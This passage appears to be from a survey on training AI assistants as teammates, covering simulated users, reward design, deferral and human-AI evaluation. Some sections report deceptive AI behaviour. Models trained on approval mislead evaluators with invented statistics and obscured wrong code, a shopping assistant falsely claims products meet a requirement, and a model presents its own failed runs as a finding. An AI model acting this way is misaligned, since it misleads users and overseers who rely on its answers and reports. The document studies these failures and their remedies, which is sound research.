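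In simulations with a language model as the programmer, the share of problems solved rose by 192% on average over a baseline trained on code segments of other lengths. In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem with the trained assistant and with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

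People liked the trained assistant, although it did less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which they accepted about 17, while the other assistant made 333, of which they accepted about 21. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so if the accepted ones were of average length, it contributed less than half as much code. Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more of the problem, so the gain in solved problems has been shown only with the simulated programmer.

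### Finished work or satisfied users

In this research too, simulated users help produce work that a program can score, while real people mostly report how they felt about the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also measured preference, and found that it depended on which simulated user the assistant was trained with. The next section discusses this result.

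| Work | Finished work scored without real users | Measured with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Similarity to an article; program tests; right answers | 201 people's ratings of their own documents and of the assistant; time taken |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Right answers | – |
| Sun, Zhou and colleagues | Functions found; right answers | Satisfaction |
| Ellis and colleagues | Programs that pass all tests | 18 people's preferences; suggestions accepted; text deleted |
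| Suh and colleagues | Checklists for replies to recorded requests | 283 people's preferences |

Time taken is the only measure in the last column that gives some information about the result without relying on people's opinions or on whether they accepted what the assistant offered.

### Training that makes people worse judges

Satisfaction would be a fair proxy for results if people could tell good work from bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects that ability in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

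For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they first watched people check code and found that participants wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

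| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After training, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they didn't miss these errors through laziness.

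For a team, this is worse than no progress, because the training raised the term for wrong answers that people switch to in the formula for the effect of showing advice, while the model's accuracy did not change. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

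Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the texts. Neither the language model nor the reward models had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could only make the answers sound more convincing. The program also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

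They reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. This time they used a newer model that could read the whole text, and they also gave the text to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

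The correction greatly weakens the paper as evidence about well-built training. It also shows that rewarding approval is dangerous when the judge can't check the answer. Many users can't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract they haven't read is about as unable to check the answer as the reward model that never saw the text, and their thumbs-up rewards the same behavior.

### Rewards that check the result

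Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for right answers or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and people were misled far less often than after training on approval. But on the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The LACIE reward addresses this because it also depends on whether a listener accepts the answer.

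The check also has to be stricter than the user's own. The programming reward that led the model to mislead people was an automatic test, but it checked no more than a hurried person would, so the model could satisfy both the test and the user.

When the result comes later, the judge can wait to see it before rating the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. A customer gets a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 model would have done gives 0.8.

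When a simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training but utility fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three televisions had 8K screens, when none did. The customer was pleased, but the utility was −1, whereas an honest answer would have left the customer with nothing to buy and a utility of 0.

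The remedy is to simulate the purchase and what the customer then discovers, and to ask for feedback afterwards. With this change, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant admitted that no television met the requirement. The simulation can run on the assistant's own model of the world. The simulation isn't given the sales conversation, so exaggerating there can't improve the simulated outcome. In an online study with real people, this training raised both their satisfaction and the utility of their choices. This study is better evidence about joint results than the human studies in the table above, though choosing among three products is a simple task.

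The rewards in this section differ in how much a model could gain by misleading its user. Zhang, Knox and Choi compare final answers with known ones, so a model gains nothing by being persuasive. Ellis and colleagues use only text that a program's author had already written. Wu and colleagues' reward combines a checked task score with a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. On documents, that rating rose by 0.30 and similarity to the target article by 0.018, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two count equally, as the formula implies, most of the gain on documents came from the unchecked rating.

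For work that has no correct answer to check against, such as a sales report, a developer could borrow the idea from the shopping experiment and collect feedback only after a simulated manager has tried to make a decision with the report.

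## Simulated users and whether the gains reach real ones

Training an assistant on whole conversations takes far more conversations than people could supply. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 100,000 in a single run of about three days. People in their later study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, so at three messages per conversation, real users would have needed about 6,500 hours to write the user messages for that run.

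Recorded conversations can only partly substitute for real users. The user's next message in a recording responds to what another model wrote, and it may make no sense after the reply from the assistant in training. A developer can use the recording to train one reply at a time but can't find out how the conversation would have continued after it. Most of the methods in the previous section therefore use a language model in place of the user, and their gains carry over to people only if that model behaves enough like a real user.

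### Ways to build a simulated user

The usual way to simulate a user is to tell an ordinary chatbot to play one with a given goal. Suh and colleagues reused the CollabLLM study's instructions to put in little effort, start with vague requests and occasionally make mistakes. This version needs no human data. A second version takes the user's first message from a real conversation, and the chatbot role-plays the rest. A third also draws a persona at random, such as an impatient user who answers clarifying questions with "just guess", or a careless one who mistypes about one word in five.

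The alternative is to fine-tune a model on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built a simulated user called UserLM this way:

1. They took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. GPT-4o summarized the user's goal in each conversation, leaving out the details. Without a goal, a developer can't direct the simulated user to a task, and with a complete one it only repeats what the goal contains.
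3. Each conversation with $K$ user messages became $K+1$ training examples. In the last one, the right output is a marker that ends the conversation.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in its base version, which Meta had not yet trained to be an assistant. Starting from an assistant gave a worse match to real users' text.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulated user when its messages pass as the real user's. Simulated users rewarded for matching the content of the real user's messages were easier to tell apart from a person.

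### How role-played users differ from people

A chatbot that plays a user tends to slip back into being an assistant. Naous and colleagues had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, then had the assistant say it wasn't sure and ask the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. Role-played users also rarely end a conversation. GPT-4o scored 1 out of 100 for ending it where the real user had, while UserLM scored 64.

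Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Both groups had the same agent and the same 165 tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's. When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to politely try another approach, whereas people complained. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once, so an assistant trained with them would get little practice at asking for missing ones, such as an order number.

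Simulated users may also notice mistakes that people miss. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user claimed. Huang compared the user's actual next message with one written at the same point by a simulated user, a role-playing GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the share of these messages that disputed or doubted what the assistant had said:

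| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, and is right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagrees with the user, and is wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agrees with the user, and is right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agrees with the user, and is wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mostly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while simulated users responded mostly to whether it was right. In one conversation, the user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user, which was supposed to hold the same view, explained what was wrong with it.

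If an assistant agrees with 100 false claims, this simulated user objects to 58 of them, while a real user objects to 12. Training that rewards only the final result would penalize such agreement too little, because the simulated user usually gives the assistant a chance to correct the error, whereas real users would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

Language models judged who was right and what counted as an objection, so the table's exact figures are uncertain. The problem also varies between models. Like people, Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often when the assistant disagreed with it, but its overall objection rate was about twice theirs. When GPT-6 Luna was told to use only knowledge the user had shown, its rate of objecting to wrong agreement fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate.

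A more realistic simulated user should make an assistant's job harder, and UserLM does. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with short programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Some of that drop may not be due to realism. UserLM passed on about 76% of the information in the problem, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands, such as a particular name for a function. No real people worked on the same problems, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users.

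### One assistant, different training partners

Suh and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for training. They started each time from Qwen2.5-3B, an assistant with about 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users, three role-played and one fine-tuned on WildChat, came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

Each conversation lasted up to five user turns, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two judge models then scored the assistant's helpfulness. The judges could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages. Reinforcement learning compared five conversations with the same starting point and made the replies in the better ones more probable. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant without a simulated user, by scoring single replies to recorded conversations.

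They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each assistant wrote the last reply, and three other judge models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. They also ran new conversations with each simulated user and scored them as in training, but out of 100.

| Training partner | WildBench requirements met | Score with basic role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user |
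|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-played user | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-played, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-played, real first message and persona | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Recorded conversations only | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-played user would see almost no difference between the trained assistants. But with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on basic role-play scored almost 10 points below the best one. The gap was the same with another simulated user, which was fine-tuned on later conversations with other models and was not used to train any of the assistants.

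In the last row, training on recordings alone did as well on WildBench as training with the fine-tuned user, and better than training with any role-played one. WildBench suits that method because it also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. But the assistant trained on recordings also beat the one trained with the basic role-played user in new conversations with the fine-tuned user, so training with a poorly built simulated user can be worse than training without one.

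Building the role-played user from a more capable model didn't significantly improve the assistant. The assistant trained with the persona version met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% when a newer model of the same size played the user and 59.2% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. With fine-tuned users, the assistant met 60.7% of the requirements when the user model had 7 billion parameters, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. The improvement from 14 to 32 billion was significant. The researchers suggest that a stronger chatbot writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger model fine-tuned on real messages imitates them better.

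### The test with 283 people

The participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
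|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-played user had raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the fine-tuned one. People noticed neither gain, not even the one with the fine-tuned user, which suggests that the judges, and not only the simulated users, rewarded something people didn't value. The judges were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did better.

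This is good evidence that the choice of simulated user affects what people prefer, but it doesn't measure the quality of the joint work, because nobody graded the finished blog posts. Both assistants in the study by Suh and colleagues also replied within one shared conversation, so people compared single replies rather than whole conversations led by each assistant. People may also prefer a reply for reasons that don't improve the result. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four models in blind conversations and preferred the two fine-tuned on people's ratings, though those two had also become more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user.

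The writing tasks were also where a difference was most likely. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user led the one trained with the basic role-played user by 12.9 percentage points on creative writing and 10.2 on editing, but there was no significant difference on mathematics or coding. The researchers suggest that mathematics and coding depend mainly on problem-solving ability, which this training didn't improve. So the experiment gives no evidence that a more realistic simulated user helps on tasks with right or wrong answers, where team accuracy is easiest to define. WildBench might miss such a benefit, though, because the assistant writes only the last reply and can't ask for missing information earlier.

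The assistants had only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and all the conversations were in English. Results for a much stronger assistant could differ in either direction. It would need less help to understand an ordinary request, but it might also be better at exploiting a simulated user's flaws. Suh and colleagues also point out that the fine-tuned user learned from replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, its replies may become unlike those replies, which would make the simulated user's reactions less realistic. They suggest simulating only a few turns from many points in real conversations, or retraining the simulated user on new conversations.

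### When role-played users were good enough

One study that measured a task result found that training with a role-played user did help real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. Each short request came from a detailed photograph caption with up to 15 details hidden. A Gemini model played the user. It had the full caption and was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

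When the assistant could ask simulated users one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses.

In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, the person looked at a photograph, wrote their own request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, the generated images matched the photographs significantly better, and people answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time.

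This result may differ from the 51% win rate for role-play because the simulated users had different jobs. Here the user only looks at a picture and answers, which a chatbot can imitate well, and the reward is based on checking the answer against known details. Suh and colleagues' simulated user has to decide what to ask for next and how to react to a draft, and the reward is another model's rating. The shopping assistants in the previous section, whose gains also reached real people, fit this pattern because their reward depended on a known requirement. The realism of the simulated user probably matters more when the reward depends more on how the user behaves.

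M R and colleagues tried to make the simulated users more realistic by training a second assistant with users who might stop answering at any point, but this didn't help. When they tested both assistants with impatient simulated users, the second recovered 65.9% of the details, against 69.1% for the one trained with patient users. The human participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so the study doesn't cover people who are still deciding what they want.

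### Conflicting evidence from customer service

Fine-tuning on real conversations doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated user for every task. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely a simulated user resembles people into an index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, the best simulated user scored 76.0, and UserLM scored 62.0, below most of the role-played users in the main comparison. UserLM put nearly twice as many names and order numbers in each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think it is too weak at following long role instructions, and Suh and colleagues expect the same of their own fine-tuned user in this setting. *OdysSim* (2026) reports a better result for a model of the same size trained on human behaviour. On the same test, the model's reactions during the conversation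 scored 93.2 for likeness to people's, compared with 93.5 for real people.

Prompting for realism can also backfire. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to the instructions for one role-played user, some of that user's features moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the shop tasks from τ-bench with participants in four countries. They first ran each task five times with a simulated user, then chose 18 tasks spread evenly across the number of successes, from zero to five. With American participants, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that this selection implies for simulated users. But agreement was much worse on particular tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the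 time on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

Some of that mismatch comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks that failed all five runs will usually have a higher success rate when retried with either simulated or real users.

That can't explain the differences between groups of people on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Training only with simulated users like these could leave an assistant least prepared for the people it already serves worst.

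The measure of success is also open to question. τ-bench automatically checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish, for example, between completing a task and correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids.

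*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) found similar results with real and simulated users, and slightly better ones with real users. In that small case study, an agent collected information from several simulated colleagues, and one person at a time replaced one of them. The researchers told participants to act as respectful colleagues, which is roughly how simulated users behave.

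### Ranking assistants and training them

Simulated users do better at comparing finished assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used 909 conversations in which people had worked with a model on mathematics tutoring or document writing. When simulated users received a profile of the person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues gave each participant a simulated twin, played by GPT-4o. The twins reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but predicted a person's individual judgements far less well than the person's own repeated judgements did. They also favoured answers in certain screen positions more strongly than people did.

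Reinforcement learning needs scores for individual conversations. Random errors in those scores largely cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but consistent errors, such as favouring a position or rating everything too highly, push every update in the same direction.

The evidence for several newer training methods comes only from tests with other simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who left information out. When tested with users who gave complete information, a small agent trained this way succeeded on 84.1% of tasks, about as many as one trained with such users (82.3%). This agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that assistants trained with a more difficult partner also cope with an easy one, but it is unknown whether the result holds for people who naturally leave things out. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents on a panel of nine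 simulated users and warns that models from different companies may share biases.

Testing with people need not be expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, or $2,830 in total, to test assistants from a project that had used about 11,000 GPU-hours.

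## What team training costs in standalone accuracy

Some of the models described so far, such as the weighted image classifier for WoofNette and the chess partners built for Maia, were better teammates but worse alone. Under deferral, however, a large enough model trained on enough data doesn't have to get worse alone to be a better partner.

### The ideal predictor

As before, $q(x)$ is 1 if the system hands case $x$ to the person and 0 if the model answers, $m(x)$ is the model's answer and $p$ the person's. The team's error rate is

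$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q(x))\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]+q(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p\neq y]\big].$$

With unlimited capacity, training can set the answer to each kind of case separately. If the system hands the case over, the model's answer has no effect. If the model keeps it, an error is least likely when the model gives the answer that is most often right for cases like this one. So a predictor that always gives the most probable answer minimizes the team's errors, whatever the rule for handing over cases. The same predictor is also the most accurate one alone. As Mou and colleagues set out, only the rule depends on the person. The system should defer when

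$$P(p=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

If a less accurate radiologist takes over in the X-ray example from the section on deferral, the developer changes the deferral rule but not the predictor. A good radiologist is still useful when there is no trade-off between standalone and team accuracy, because she may have information that isn't in the image and so can beat even the best possible predictor.

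The argument carries over to advice if the chance that the person adopts the model's answer depends only on the model's inputs, because that chance then changes how much a case counts but not which answer is best for it. The argument can fail if reliance depends on something missing from those inputs. Suppose 100 patients have identical scans, and the scan is the model's only input. Fifty patients move freely, and 5 of them have a fracture. The other 50 are in pain, and 35 of them have a fracture. The doctor rules out a fracture in the patients who move freely and takes the model's answer for the rest. The model's most accurate answer is "no fracture", which is right for 60 patients, and the team is then also right for 45 + 15 = 60. If the model answered "fracture", it would be right for only 40 patients alone, but the team would be right for 45 + 35 = 80. Adding pain to the model's inputs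 would remove the conflict, because the model could then answer each group separately and be right for 80 patients by itself.

### A small model and two groups

The trade-off returns when the model is too small to do well on everything. Suppose group A makes up 75% of cases and group B the other 25%. A small model can reach 95% accuracy on one group, but then it gets 65% on the other. A larger model reaches 95% on both.

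| | People | Small model fitted to A | Small model fitted to B | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on group A | 90% | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| Right on group B | 60% | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Right overall, alone | 82.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95% |
| People decide A, model decides B | – | 83.75% | 91.25% | 91.25% |

Ordinary training fits group A because that group is larger. Fitting group B instead lowers the model's standalone accuracy by 15 points and gives a team accuracy of 91.25%.

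The improvement from 83.75% to 91.25% overstates the benefit of specializing. The model fitted to A beats people on both groups, so a sensible rule would let it decide every case and score 87.5%. Specializing therefore adds only 3.75 points. With the larger model, the same division of labour lowers accuracy from 95% to 91.25%, because people take three quarters of the cases and do worse on them than the model would.

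The trade-off disappears well before the small model masters both groups. Suppose the model gets a share $z$ right on the group it wasn't fitted to. If it is fitted to A and decides every case, its accuracy is $0.7125+0.25z$. If it is fitted to B and paired with people, the team's accuracy is 0.9125 as long as $z$ is below 0.9. The two are equal at $z=0.8$. Above that, the ordinary model, fitted to A, is more accurate alone and is also part of the most accurate arrangement.

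If the model only advises, the result depends on when people rely on it, as it did in the hundred cases of the first section. Here the model fitted to B is the better adviser only for people who rely on it more than three times as often on group B as on group A.

All of this requires knowing which cases each member handles well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theorem that a team generally can't outperform both members if the rule for combining their answers uses only their overall accuracies. In the example, such a rule would give every case to whichever member had the higher overall accuracy.

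A similar pattern appeared with real data in the Galaxy Zoo experiment in *Learning to Complement Humans*. On one of the five classes, the jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one when both worked alone, but fewer when both could consult people. The jointly trained model consulted people more often, but not by enough to explain the difference. As described earlier, joint training generally helped the smallest models most, and the WoofNette trade-off depended on stopping training early.

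### Joint and staged training

Staged training fits the predictor before the deferral rule. In the two-group example, it would produce the model fitted to A and a rule that never defers, with an accuracy of 87.5%, while joint training could find the 91.25% solution. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how large this gap can get.

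They measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can sort in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. Write $d_H$ for the VC dimension of the predictors and $d_R$ for that of the deferral rules. Their theorem concerns the worst-case gap $\Delta$ between the error rates of staged and joint training, for the best choice of model classes with those dimensions:

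$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

An example with a square shows where the lower bound comes from. Four almost equally common kinds of case sit at its corners, and diagonally opposite corners share an answer. A straight line can classify any three corners correctly but not all four, so training determines which corner the line misses. Suppose the person is right only at the top left. Joint training produces a line that misses the top left and leaves that corner to the person, so the team makes no errors. Staged training produces a line that misses the rarest corner. If the person is also wrong there, the team errs on nearly $1/(3+1)$, or a quarter, of all cases.

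For predictors with a VC dimension of 1,000, the lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points. The upper bound also shrinks as the predictors become richer than the rules, but it holds for well-chosen classes, so it doesn't guarantee a small gap for any particular neural network. Both bounds describe the least favourable combination of cases and person, and an ordinary task may show a much smaller gap. Charusaie and colleagues add that a large predictor may still need to defer, but it may not need information about the person during training.

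Limited data can favour either joint or staged training. *Learning to Complement Humans* points out that a developer with few cases must limit the model's capacity to prevent overfitting, which recreates the small-model problem however much computing power is available. But joint training needs the person's answer on every training case. A hospital might have 100,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and only 1,000 that its current radiologist has read. Staged training can fit the predictor on all 100,000 and use the 1,000 just for the rule. Error from limited data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases would cut the predictor's share of that error to about a tenth of its size.

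Charusaie and colleagues prove error bounds that favour staged training in this situation, provided the model can represent the best possible predictor. Under the same condition, the ideal predictor needs no information about the person. A developer with a small model and few human answers has no such assurance and would have to try both methods.

### When trust depends on the model's answers

More capacity doesn't help if how much people rely on the model in one case depends on what it did in others. You then can't choose each answer separately, because a correct answer that contradicts the person may lead them to ignore good advice later.

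Amin and colleagues assumed that an unsure person adopts the model's answer as often as it has agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. Under this assumption, the less accurate model can be the better adviser, as the two-group example shows. Suppose people are sure about group A and unsure about group B, each case has two possible answers, and the mistakes of person and model are independent. On group A, people are right 90% of the time and the larger model 95%, so they agree on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. People then take the model's advice on 86% of group B, and the team is right 90.0% of the time overall. A second model copies people's answers on group A, mistakes included, and is still right on 95% of group B. People take all of its advice on group B, and the team is right 91.25% of the time. The copying model is 3.75 points less accurate alone, but the team is 1.2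 points more accurate with it, even though the example puts no limit on model capacity.

That is a small gain in return for deliberately repeating people's errors. It matters only if a person must have the final say, since the larger model scores 95% by itself. The gain also depends on people having no better guide than their agreement with the model, so telling them the model's accuracy on each group, as suggested earlier, might remove the trade-off without making the model worse.

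### Do standalone scores predict usefulness?

The ideal-predictor argument also assumes that the model gets the same input whether or not a person is involved, but a chatbot's input comes from its user. A model that is best at answering complete exam questions may not be best at answering the incomplete versions that people type.

Chang and colleagues compared how often a model answered each question correctly alone with how often people did when using it. The correlation across questions was about 0.45. It would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using the model had been exactly as accurate as the model alone. The model's standalone accuracy correlated even less, at 0.26 or 0.27, with how much people improved with its help. Combining the model's accuracy alone with people's accuracy alone raised the correlation with joint accuracy to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether people had tried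 the question first.

Some of the mismatch between a model's accuracy and that of people using it comes from the answer format benchmarks use. The two differed by 21 percentage points on average when the model had to reply with a single letter, as in many published tests, and by 10 points when it could answer in its own words.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 points and Llama by 23, a gap of 6 points. Chang and colleagues found a gap of 25 points between the same models working alone.

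*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an analysis that used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The analysis gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. Separating these abilities improved the statistical model's predictions by about five standard errors. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. Less able people gained the most, though the most able still had the highest scores.

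Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the field may be optimizing for the wrong thing by concentrating on solo benchmarks. Their data only partly support this. The separate solo and collaborative abilities they found are those of people, and standalone scores correctly predicted which of the two models would help people more, though they greatly overstated the difference. Because the two models were far apart in ability, the comparison doesn't show whether standalone scores would correctly rank closely matched models, the kind most buyers choose between.

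*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested assistants that look up answers in documents, using models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Here too, a person using the assistant did significantly better than the assistant alone at every model size. Participants rated how far they could rely on the assistant at 3.8 out of 5 for the smallest model, 3.4 for the middle one and 4.2 for the largest, so their ratings didn't rise consistently with size.

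Benchmarks can also hide differences in the work that models do by themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the output meets, and 100% means Epoch could automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met the standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

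Epoch tested the models alone, not in teams, so a 17-point gap in finished work doesn't show how much more one would help an employee than the other. That would partly depend on how easily the employee could spot the faults. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, which anyone can see. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. That would have misled someone who read only the write-up. Both faults can be scored as missed requirements, but the second would do a team much more harm.

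### Where should the research effort go?

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. They expect these to shift AI development from replacing people towards augmenting them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt is a fellow, lists its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

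Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue along the same lines in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, but keep standalone tests as a first tier because they are fast and cheap. The second tier would use simulated users to try out designs, and the last would test systems close to release with real people. Kulveit and colleagues concede that involving people is slower and more expensive, and suggest shared platforms to spread the cost.

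Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Bansal and colleagues as showing that maximizing standalone accuracy can lower a team's utility because people struggle to predict very complex models. But Bansal's experiments on whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate involved no people, and on real records, training the AI for team performance lowered the payoffs the team would have collected.

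In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) accept that automation is sometimes good, but think that too much AI research is devoted to it, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. In their view, collaboration raises technical problems that researchers pursuing automation tend to neglect. One is speed, since a person can't have a conversation with a system that takes 20 minutes to answer each question. Another is building "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can step in partway.

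Such agents need records of how people work, not only of what they produce. Programmers have left many such records in public code repositories, but lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents could produce only finished, unreadable programs. They think engineers would then have found the agents a replacement instead of an amplifier. They also observe that companies now collecting work records in other professions often want them for automation, so the same data could be used either to assist workers or to replace them.

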